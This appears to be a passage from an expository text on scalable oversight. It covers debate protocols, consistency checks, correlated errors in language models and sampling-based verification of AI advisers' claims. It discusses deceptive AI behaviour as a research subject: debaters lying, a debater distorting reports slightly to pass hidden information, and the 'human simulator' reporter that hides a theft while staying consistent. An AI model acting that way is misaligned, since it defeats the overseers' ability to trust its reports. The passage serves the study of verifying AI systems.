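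Questioning two opposed advisers also helps when the oracle is a laboratory. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman consider a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction means making the proteins and imaging them. Two advisers report experimental results for proteins on which the models disagree. If their reports differ, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments, learns which adviser lied, and relies on the other for the rest. For a simple measure of error, the full protocol needs only one experiment to pick, with high probability, a model that is wrong at most 1% more often than the better one. The researcher can also choose a different margin. Matching this with one adviser would take experiments on almost all possible inputs. However, the advisers' work can grow exponentially with the length of an input unless they already know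 a good deal about the models. The team proves that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no general protocol with this kind of accuracy can avoid this growth.

### How little the verifier has to read

A person's time is limited, so the length of a debate may matter less than how much of it she has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when one of the debaters is honest.

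Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit with s two-input gates, and everyone knows how the gates connect. The adviser writes down the value of every gate. If the adviser's output is wrong, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and the opponent names such a gate. The verifier reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with 2³⁰ gates, slightly more than a billion, she reads 33 bits in total.

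The same idea shortens the game on a quantified formula. At the end of that game, the verifier has to evaluate a condition. The adviser can do this for her gate by gate while the opponent looks for a wrong gate, so she has to check only one gate herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the functions a verifier can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant multiple of log n for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by letting the computer consult a reference text of reasonable length, which can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

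No protocol can do much better. A verifier who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can look at fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, she therefore has to read at least log₂ n bits. If she can toss coins and be wrong a third of the time, this minimum falls only to log₂ n − 3.

For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this minimum at around 20 queries. The number of bits their protocol needs depends on the size of the circuit that judges the debate. With n² gates, it would be about 43. That is still very few, but the count excludes most of the work.

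For the verifier to read only 33 bits, the adviser has to write down more than a billion gate values, and the opponent has to find one that is wrong. The definition doesn't limit the length of the transcript or the debaters' computing power. For hard problems in PSPACE, an honest adviser may need exponential time even to choose its first move. The count also gives every bit equal weight, although checking an "and" gate takes a moment and forming a legal opinion can take an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters' limited computing power and steps that require human judgment as open problems for their measure.

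*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a 2024 protocol that limits both debaters to polynomial time. The adviser goes through a computation one step at a time, and the opponent can stop the adviser at any step and have the verifier check that step. The verifier consults the oracle far fewer times than the computation has steps. But the result must not be too sensitive to small changes in the oracle's answers, and the debaters must be able to feasibly carry out the full computation.

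The 2024 protocol also fixes a weakness that Irving and colleagues had acknowledged in the halving game. If a computation includes a thousand coin tosses, a dishonest adviser can report a thousand heads, and the opponent cannot point to a wrong step because each toss is plausible on its own. In the newer protocol, each adviser supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides the toss. The result is random as long as at least one adviser chooses their number at random.

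### What debate assumes

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) starts from the expectation that the correct side will usually have more and better arguments. Its theorems replace this with a set of stricter assumptions, any of which real advisers could fail to meet.

At least one adviser has to argue for the truth. If both had reported a closing balance of £4,310, there would have been no dispute and the verifier would have checked nothing. Debate relies on a zero-sum reward to prevent such false agreement, since each adviser gains by exposing the other's lies. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both advisers for appearing honest, because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman suggest that refereed protocols often keep their guarantees when both parties simply want to win, citing the commercial application as support.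 That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from disputes about exactly specified programs.

The reward gives an adviser no reason to challenge a false claim that it also believes, and two copies of one model may well share mistakes because they had the same training. If only one adviser is mistaken, the two will disagree, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater convinced of a wrong answer could defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the right one. Training might also fail to produce an opponent that reliably catches lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a version that starts lying again.

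Even if the truthful side wins, the guarantee covers only the verdict. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can distort its reports too slightly to lose the debate, and use those distortions to pass on information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information passed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The advisers also have to be about equally able, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose having the same network play both sides. This equalises their skill, but one side still has to speak first. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove that in a simple model, where debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge who reasons perfectly, speaking second never hurts a debater and can help. Irving and colleagues saw the same effect when programs debated which digit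 an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a judge program. The honest side won 67% of the time when it went first and 82% when it went second. Making the liar name its digit in advance raised these figures to 87% and 90%, so commitment helped more than going second did. Running each debate twice with the order swapped would remove the remaining imbalance, but it would double the amount of judging.

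The most doubtful assumption is that refuting a lie is no harder than telling it. It holds for the bank account, where an opponent that has run the program only has to compare balances. But both sides may know that a long argument about a less orderly subject contains a flaw, and neither may be able to find it. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power.

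A debate can also be too short to reveal the truth. In Kovařík and Carey's model, truth is sure to win if there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts, because either debater can then reveal them all. With fewer rounds, the error can be large. If the question is whether ten fair coins show an even number of heads, a judge who has seen nine of them can still only guess. The halving game avoids this problem by letting debaters make claims about subtotals as well as single facts. Irving and colleagues observe that this works perfectly when the evidence combines in a way as simple as addition, but may not work for evidence in general.

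Every debate also has to end in a step the verifier can check herself. In the bank example, she needed the overdraft rule and a record of transaction 700,000 that neither adviser could alter, and she had to apply the rule correctly. Irving and colleagues describe a coin toss that both debaters have seen but the judge never will. If one says heads and the other says tails, nothing either adds can help the judge decide.

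## The case that questions expose contradictions but not falsehoods

When two debaters disagree about a coin toss that the verifier never saw, she can still question each of them and check each story for contradictions. Sceptics think that most questioning consists of such *consistency checks*, which test whether several answers can all be true at once, without the verifier knowing which of them are true.

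*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies such checks to AI systems whose answers people can't judge directly. In one example, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The verifier can be sure of that without knowing how good Argentina's team is, but she can't tell which forecast is wrong.

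A single contradiction shows that at least one of an adviser's answers is false, so the sceptics' case concerns advisers whose answers show none. Consistency is weak evidence that those answers are true if many false answers would also have been consistent, and how many would have been depends on the verifier's questions.

### Asking the same question many times

If a question has one correct answer and the adviser gives two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. If it gives the same answer 20 times, the evidence is closer to agreement among 20 witnesses the more independent the adviser's errors are from one answer to the next.

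Suppose she draws a question at random and asks it n times, scoring each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each answer is correct with probability p, so the variance of a single score is p(1 − p). Let c be the correlation between any two scores on the same question. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the average. The sum of the scores has n variance terms of p(1 − p) each, and n(n − 1) covariance terms of c·p(1 − p) each. Dividing by n² gives

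variance of the average = p(1 − p) × [c + (1 − c)/n].

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows. With a correlation of 0.8, ten answers reduce the variance to 82% of a single answer's and 100 answers reduce it to 80.2%, but it never falls below 80%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)c). At that correlation, the effective number never exceeds 1.25, so a thousand repeated answers reduce the variance less than two independent ones would.

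An adviser that answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly could produce this correlation if it gave a fixed answer to four questions in five, however often the verifier asked, and an independently drawn answer each time to the rest. Suppose 70% of its answers are correct in both groups. If the verifier asks each question many times and takes the majority answer, she gets nearly all the variable questions right, and her overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. But 30% of the fixed answers are still wrong, and repeating the questions doesn't help her find them.

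Language models do make errors of this kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's standard answer to each trivia or science question with 15 more sampled answers. They call an error self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The team also tested semantic entropy, which treats an answer as suspect if the samples differ widely in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, this method ranked a randomly chosen error that varied between samples as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer 88% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The method's failure on these errors follows almost from their definition,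 so the trend with model size is more informative.

Reasoning before answering seems to have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) gave two Qwen3 models each problem in five benchmarks eight times with reasoning switched on and eight times with it off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average, which roughly offset the harm that matching errors did to majority voting. A verifier who repeats her questions to a reasoning model will therefore get fewer wrong answers, but the ones she gets are more likely to agree with each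 other.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a weak correlation between agreement and correctness, from 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi notes that the data came from separate runs by students on a graduate course, with no record of the exact model versions, so the 48% is a rough figure.

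The verifier could instead put the question to several different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine model judges was 0.391. By the formula above, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the total above 2.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Tan and colleagues, however, found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The two findings are compatible because a second model may avoid most of the first one's errors and still tend to match it when both are wrong. Asking a different model is therefore a better test than asking the same one again,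 but its agreement is still much weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

### Asking logically related questions

An adviser that repeats one wrong answer may still contradict itself when the verifier asks a related question. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero this way. The engine plays chess far better than any person and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A novice can't tell whether a rating is right, but she knows that some pairs of positions must have the same rating. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board shouldn't change the rating. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the rating either.

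The team checked whether the engine rated 200,000 pawnless positions the same after rotation or reflection, and ran other checks on 400,000 positions from recorded games. Ratings of equivalent pawnless positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Some of the failures were blunders that anyone could recognise. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black made that move.

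Large failures were rare, so the method of looking for them mattered. An evolutionary algorithm designed to find positions that maximised the contradiction found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Letting the engine search eight times as much per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

For forecasting, the team put 380 questions with 1,220 variants to two OpenAI models. They took most of the questions from an existing dataset and created the rest. Four rules linked the answers. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Rewording a question must not change the forecast. Some quantities can only move one way, such as the men's 100-metre record, which can't get slower. And by Bayes' rule, the probability of A times that of B given A must equal the probability of B times that of A given B. The team scored each violation from 0 to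 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Trend over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The models are several generations old, so the rates are of little current interest. The last column matters more because it shows that an instruction that nearly eliminated contradictions on one check did not improve results on the others. Success on the checks a developer has trained for may therefore be weak evidence of success on the rest.

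Even perfect scores would not have shown that the forecasts were accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the negation, rewording and Bayes checks without knowing anything about the world.

### Changing one fact

The verifier can also change a detail of the case and check whether the answer changes in the right direction. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects whose details came from real criminal records. They made ten variants of each suspect with a better or worse record, changing the number of past crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. At least one decision in each pair is wrong if a worse record never counts in a suspect's favour.

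A model with no such reversals could still make terrible decisions. A model that refused bail to everyone would pass, as would one that set its threshold for past crimes far too high. So would a model that looked only at a suspect's age, because the variants left age unchanged. The probe tests whether changing a fact moves the adviser's decision in the wrong direction, but it can't show whether the adviser gives that fact the right weight or what else it relies on.

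Which fact the verifier rewords also matters. In a second legal experiment, the team reworded one fact in each of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and gave the cases to a program that predicts whether the court found a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact to which the program gave most weight reversed half of its predictions of no violation. The team identified that fact by looking inside the program, which a verifier limited to questions can't do.

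### The linearity test

These probes found contradictions, but their probability of catching an error was not known. Property testing, a branch of computer science, provides such probabilities for some consistency checks. Its methods examine a few randomly chosen parts of a large object to tell whether the whole has some property or is far from having it. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) traces the field's unofficial beginning to a test of linearity by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld.

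Imagine a lamp with 20 switches, some of which are live. Moving a live switch turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. The other switches do nothing, and the lamp is off when all 20 are down. It is therefore on exactly when an odd number of live switches are up. The adviser knows which switches are live. The verifier can see neither the wiring nor the lamp, but she can ask about any of the 1,048,576 settings of the switches. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, she proceeds as follows:

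1. She draws two settings, x and y, at random.
2. She forms a third setting, z, in which a switch is up if it is up in exactly one of x and y.
3. She asks for the state of the lamp at x, y and z, and accepts if the first two answers add up to the third, counting 1 + 1 as 0.

True answers always pass. A live switch that is up in both x and y adds two to their combined count and nothing to the count for z, so it doesn't change whether either total is odd or even. Functions that obey this rule for every x and y are called *linear*, and there is exactly one for each possible wiring.

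For any fixed set of answers, let a be the largest share of settings on which they match some possible wiring. The answers pass one round with probability at most a, a bound that *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs* credits to a 1996 analysis. For each wiring S, let m(S) be the share of settings on which the answers match S minus the share on which they differ. The probability of a pass, expanded as a sum over all wirings, is ½ + ½ Σ m(S)³. The squares of the m(S) add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes is no larger than the largest m(S), which is 2a − 1. The probability of a pass is therefore at most ½ + ½(2a − 1) = a.

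If the answers differ from every possible wiring on at least 1% of settings, each round detects this with probability at least 1%, and 300 rounds all miss it less than 5% of the time. Those rounds take 900 questions, however many switches there are. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) shows that no test can do much better, since detecting answers that differ on a fraction ε of settings takes at least on the order of 1/ε questions. The test also tolerates occasional errors. An adviser that is wrong on one setting in 10,000 fails a round with probability at most 3 in 10,000, because each of the three settings is random when considered alone.

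The bound assumes that the adviser's answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. An adviser that remembers its answers for x and y can always choose a consistent answer for z, unless the verifier can reset it between questions.

Suppose switch 7 is live and the adviser answers as if it weren't. Its answers describe a lamp that could exist, so they always pass every round, but they are wrong whenever switch 7 is up, which is half of all settings. Any other false wiring would also pass and be wrong half the time, because two different wirings always disagree on exactly half of the settings. A pass is good evidence that the adviser's answers are close to one of 1,048,576 linear functions. All but one of those functions are wrong half the time, and the test gives the verifier no reason to prefer the right one.

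Questioning does let the verifier hold the adviser to one consistent account. If its answers match some wiring except on a fraction ε of settings, she can recover that wiring's answer at any setting x. She draws a random setting r, combines it with x as in step 2, asks about r and the combined setting, and adds the two answers. According to *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), the sum matches that wiring's answer with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This is why theorists use the linearity test as a first step in longer proofs. It rejects answers that aren't close to any linear function, and later steps examine which linear function the answers describe. For the lamp, examining which function they describe requires a reference question, such as one about a setting she has seen for herself.

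### When a false set of answers satisfies every relation

The argument extends to any set of consistency checks. Suppose the verifier tests certain relations between answers, and both the true answers and some false set of answers satisfy all of them. Completeness requires her to accept an honest adviser, so she also accepts, with the same probability, a dishonest one who gives the false answers. Asking more questions or choosing them more cleverly makes no difference as long as the false answers also satisfy the new relations.

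The argument doesn't apply to Freivalds' check or sum-check, because the verifier compares the adviser's answers with something she already has, as well as with each other. In Freivalds' check she has the tables A and B, and in sum-check she has the formula for g.

The argument assumes that some false set of answers satisfies every relation tested, and that the adviser can find it. The first premise is easy to establish for forecasts. A forecaster can pick one possible future and give 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. Its forecasts obey all the rules of probability, whether or not that future comes about.

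Consistency could still be evidence of accuracy if advisers that are badly wrong are also careless. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, looked for this link in forecasters built on eight language models. They applied ten checks and measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

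The best check used the rule that the probability of A, times that of B given A, equals the probability of both. The size of the violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. A strong correlation could help a verifier choose between forecasters, but it does not guarantee that any particular forecast is accurate.

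The team also adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecaster did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The experiment was small because the method needs many extra forecasts. It is still better evidence on the sceptics' point than the correlations, because it changed consistency without changing the underlying model.

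### Using coherence to find the truth

Some researchers use coherence to produce answers when nobody has correct labels. One method, internal coherence maximisation, has a model label a set of statements as true or false. The method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and related methods have matched training on correct labels.

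The same paper offers an explanation for that success that fits the sceptics' argument, even though the success seems to count against it. Searching for coherent answers works like a preference for simple hypotheses, and the pretrained model determines what counts as simple. The search uses no labels, but the model has already learned a great deal about the world from its training data, and that knowledge favours the true set of answers over false sets that are equally coherent.

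If so, coherence should fail when the model's training makes something other than truth stand out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested an extreme case where the desired answer to "which poem is better?" was always the poem that mentioned the sun. As expected, internal coherence maximisation did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

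Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found failures in more ordinary tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems, with a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from every method except one group of ensembles matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Checking for coherence can't rule out such labels, because the denial of a conservative-sounding statement usually doesn't sound conservative, so political leaning can pass a negation check just as truth does.

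Many of these methods also read the model's internal activations, which gave them more information than a verifier can get from questions alone. The study tested only a few methods on fairly small models, and larger models may do better. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to show that a method had found the wrong pattern.

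### The human simulator

An adviser that needs a coherent set of false answers can take one from the verifier's own beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show if it follows a given plan, and a part of it called the reporter answers people's questions about what is going on. Its developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

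- The *direct translator* takes what the system has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. The system must have worked this out to predict the video correctly. The direct translator would report the theft. The human simulator says that the diamond is still there and that nobody has touched the camera, and it gives the same answers however often the verifier asks. Its answers to related questions are also consistent with these, because they all describe the vault as a person watching the video would believe it to be. If the verifier judges answers by what she would conclude herself, the simulator passes every check she can evaluate.

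This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases, so nothing in the training inherently selects for the honest one. If people label some cases wrongly, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

Changing one fact and comparing the answers might help. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but in the video of one, the picture rips and reveals an empty pedestal. A simulator that treats each case separately will report tampering in that video and deny it in the other. The verifier may then suspect that the simulator's answers depend on what she can see rather than on what happened. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing the reporter for such patterns during training, but the penalty might instead teach the reporter to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. They suspect that some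 way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

### Whether lies are costly to keep consistent

Defenders of consistency checks can accept that false but coherent answers exist and still argue that such answers are hard to maintain. A dishonest adviser must fit each answer to all the others it might have to give, including answers to questions the verifier hasn't chosen yet, while an honest one only has to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that answering honestly requires the least computation if the verifier draws related cases at random from an exponentially large set. Fluri and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they suggest that consistency checks could detect lies, but their experiments don't test it.

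The assumption is false for the lamp. An adviser that leaves out switch 7 has to keep more than a million answers consistent, but it does so by counting the remaining live switches, which is no more work than telling the truth. The number of relations a liar must satisfy is therefore a poor measure of how hard the lie is to maintain. A lie is easy to maintain whenever some short rule generates all the false answers, and becomes hard when no such rule exists or when the lie repeatedly conflicts with facts the verifier already knows.

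The experiments with language models give the defenders only limited support. Making forecasts consistent does take extra computation, which limited Paleka and colleagues to testing their adjustments in a few set-ups. But models often contradict themselves without any apparent reason to lie. In the same study, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the negation rule by more than the permitted margin on over half of the pairs. A verifier who treated every contradiction as a sign of dishonesty would have rejected honest forecasters along with dishonest ones. The models that Tan and colleagues tested also repeated some of their errors 16 times out of 16, although nobody had instructed them to keep their answers consistent. None of these studies set a model to lie under cross-examination and measured how much computation it needed, so their evidence is indirect.

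The problem could get worse as advisers become more capable. An adviser can look consistent by satisfying only the checks that people can apply, and the work this takes depends mainly on how people think. Answering honestly requires the adviser to translate its own understanding into human terms, which may take more and more work as that understanding grows more complicated. Christiano and colleagues argue that beyond some point, merely looking consistent could take less computation than answering honestly. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honest answers a large computational advantage.

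## Whether claims that rest on human judgment can be checked by sampling

A false but coherent set of answers can pass every consistency check, but the verifier can expose it by comparing the answers with facts she can look up. When a claim rests on human judgment, she can get some of those facts by asking a person who is qualified to judge. For example, if the adviser has said which of a contract's 400 clauses are enforceable, she can ask a lawyer about any particular clause. Each opinion takes the lawyer time, so she wants to know how many clauses she must ask about before she can trust the adviser on the rest.

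### Why the algebra needs every judgment

The last step of sum-check would require the value of a polynomial at a random point, which generally depends on every one of the lawyer's opinions. A contract with only four clauses shows why. Label the clauses (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and write f for the lawyer's opinion of each, with 1 for enforceable and 0 for unenforceable. The simplest polynomial that matches all four opinions has this value at the point (3,5):

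8·f(0,0) − 10·f(0,1) − 12·f(1,0) + 15·f(1,1).

Every opinion has a nonzero weight, so the verifier needs all four to compute the value. The lawyer can't give her the value directly, because there is no clause (3,5) to have an opinion about. The adviser could compute it, but the verifier would have nothing to check it against.

Irving, who with Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, generalises from this in a post called *The need to relativise in debate*. He argues that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to matter for AI safety, because we can ask people questions but can't write a person down as a circuit and evaluate it at points like (3,5). He lists what interactive proofs need to cover three classes of problems, with and without this requirement. The largest, RE, contains every claim that some computer program would confirm, given enough time, if it were true.

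| Problems | Enough without an oracle | Enough with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two provers that cannot communicate with each other | two competing provers that can query each other |
| RE | two provers that share entangled quantum bits | two competing provers that can point into a table of unlimited size |

In the NEXP row, each competing prover can ask the other a series of questions, and the other must answer each one without seeing the earlier ones. The answering prover therefore has to commit in advance to a proof that may be exponentially long, although the verifier sees only a small part of it. Irving doesn't propose the RE row for practical use, since no computer has unlimited memory. The results in the right-hand column also require the provers to really compete and play well, whereas in the middle column they may all be dishonest.

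Irving calls his rule a heuristic and admits he hasn't defined exactly what a non-relativising result is. He would welcome an exception, because methods that fail with oracles are often more powerful. The rule also applies only when the verifier is something like a person. A program that checks greatest common divisors, like the one in Amit and colleagues' experiment, can use any algebra. Relativising also isn't enough to make a result useful, because an oracle available to everyone can represent what people are able to judge but not what an adviser knows by intuition and can't explain.

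### Why one altered judgment is enough

Suppose the adviser claims that all 400 clauses are enforceable, but the lawyer would approve every clause except number 212. A dishonest adviser can pretend that the lawyer approved clause 212 and otherwise follow the honest adviser's procedure, so its replies are the ones an honest adviser would give about a sound contract. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the lawyer about clause 212, and the replies give her no reason to pick that clause.

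If the bad clause is equally likely to be any of the 400, and she asks the lawyer about q of them, her chance of finding it is at most q/400. A verifier who always accepts sound contracts must therefore ask about at least 380 clauses to catch the bad one 95% of the time. Further questions to the adviser don't help, because it can answer them as if the contract were sound.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general theorem of this kind. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* that it rules out succinct proofs for oracle-aided computations in general, if the number of times the verifier consults the oracle must grow more slowly than the number of times the computation does. The theorem covers conversations as well as written proofs. It holds even if the verifier needs protection only from advisers with limited computing power, so the usual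 cryptographic tools can't get around it.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, add that the theorem concerns a random oracle, whose answers are like independent coin tosses. They picture the computation behind it as a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each laboratory test. The adviser claims that some molecule passes every test. A dishonest adviser can pick a molecule at random and act as if it had passed. The verifier can expose this only by having that molecule tested.

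The theorem rules out a single-adviser protocol that works for every such computation, but not protocols for narrower kinds of claim. It also doesn't apply to debate, where an honest opponent only has to name clause 212. A real lawyer's opinions, unlike coin tosses, can also be related. If clause 213 refers to clause 212, her opinion of one may reveal something about the other, and a protocol might be able to use such connections.

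### Claims that survive a few wrong judgments

Chen and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting the claims they consider. They call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when up to some fraction e of the oracle's answers change. Many votes and averages are robust, but a claim that all 400 clauses are enforceable is not robust in any useful sense, because one changed answer reverses it.

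Suppose a council receives 100,000 letters about a proposed bypass, and the adviser claims that most of them oppose it. A clerk can tell whether any one letter does. If only 45% do, the adviser can support its claim only by misreporting more than 5% of the letters. In general, if errors in up to a fraction e of the answers would not change the true output, a false output requires errors in more than that fraction. The chance that n random checks miss every error is then less than (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1%, 299 checks have at least a 95% chance of finding an error, whether there are 100,000 judgments or 100 million.

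For a simple count like this, the council could estimate the share of objections from its own random sample of letters. An adviser becomes more useful when the judgments feed into a long calculation. The verifier must then also check that the adviser asked the right questions and that the answers lead to the claimed output. When all the questions are known in advance, the protocol of Chen and colleagues works like this:

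1. The adviser carries out the whole computation and records each question with its answer.
2. The two parties run an *interactive proof of proximity*, which lets the verifier test a long record by reading only a few entries. It very probably rejects a record that differs in more than a fraction e of its entries from every record that would give the claimed output. At the end, the verifier names the entries she needs.
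3. The adviser sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the clerk and rejects the claim if any answer is different. She then uses the entries to complete the test from step 2.
4. The adviser proves that the computation really does ask those questions, using the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for ordinary computations. This step needs no human judgment, because the questions depend only on the input.

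If the claim is false, the true record is too far from any record that would support the claim, so the true record will very probably fail the proximity test. The checks in steps 3 and 4 give the adviser almost no chance of sending anything but entries from the true record. This guarantee holds however much computing power the adviser has.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Step 4 fails if one judgment determines the next question. Suppose the clerk first marks the letters that object. A program then pairs these letters in order, and the clerk judges whether the letters in each pair give the same main reason. To check that a question asks about the right pair, the verifier needs to know which letters the clerk marked, so checking the questions also involves human judgments.

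Another proximity test on the first-stage record would show the verifier only that the pairs follow from some record close to the true one, and there are many such records. If the adviser leaves out just the first objection, every pair changes, from 1–2, 3–4 and so on to 2–3, 4–5 and so on. The adviser could wait until the verifier names the pairs she wants to read, and then choose a first-stage record that makes those pairs look favourable. Her random sample would give no guarantee, because the list would not be fixed before she chose the sample.

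Chen and colleagues therefore have the adviser send a checksum of each stage's record before the verifier asks anything. A checksum is a string computed from the record in such a way that two different records can't share one if both are close enough to the true record. The adviser may still start from a slightly false record, but it can't switch to another after seeing the questions. The adviser and verifier then run a proximity test for each stage, working backwards from the last. At the first stage, the questions depend only on the letters, so the adviser can prove its answers as in step 4.

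The definition of robustness must also account for the fact that the program may ask different questions after an answer is changed. A later answer counts as an error only if it is wrong for the question the program actually asked.

All the stages share one error tolerance, e, so adding stages means that some tests have to be more sensitive. The number of judgments to check grows roughly as (d log d)/e for d stages. Ten stages need about 29 times as many checks as one, ignoring constant factors. The work for the verifier's computer grows with e times the total number of judgments. A higher tolerance therefore saves the clerk time but gives the computer more work, which is usually worthwhile.

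Cryptography greatly reduces the work the protocol requires. In another version by Chen and colleagues, the adviser arranges its record in a hash tree, which gives a short fingerprint of the whole record and lets the adviser later reveal single entries but not alter them. The adviser then proves that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. Only after this proof, as in Freivalds' check, the verifier picks 2/e entries at random and checks them with the clerk.

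With e = 1%, she checks 200 entries, and a dishonest adviser escapes detection about 13% of the time. With 299 checks, this falls below 5%. The number of checks no longer depends on the number of stages. But the guarantee assumes that the adviser can't find two records with the same fingerprint. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by letting the verifier reset the adviser between questions.

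Goldwasser and Kalai replace the conversation with a short written proof that the adviser can update as its work continues. The verifier needs a secret key so that the adviser can't tell which answers she will check. Only someone with the key can use the proof, which is a drawback if the council wants to convince its critics.

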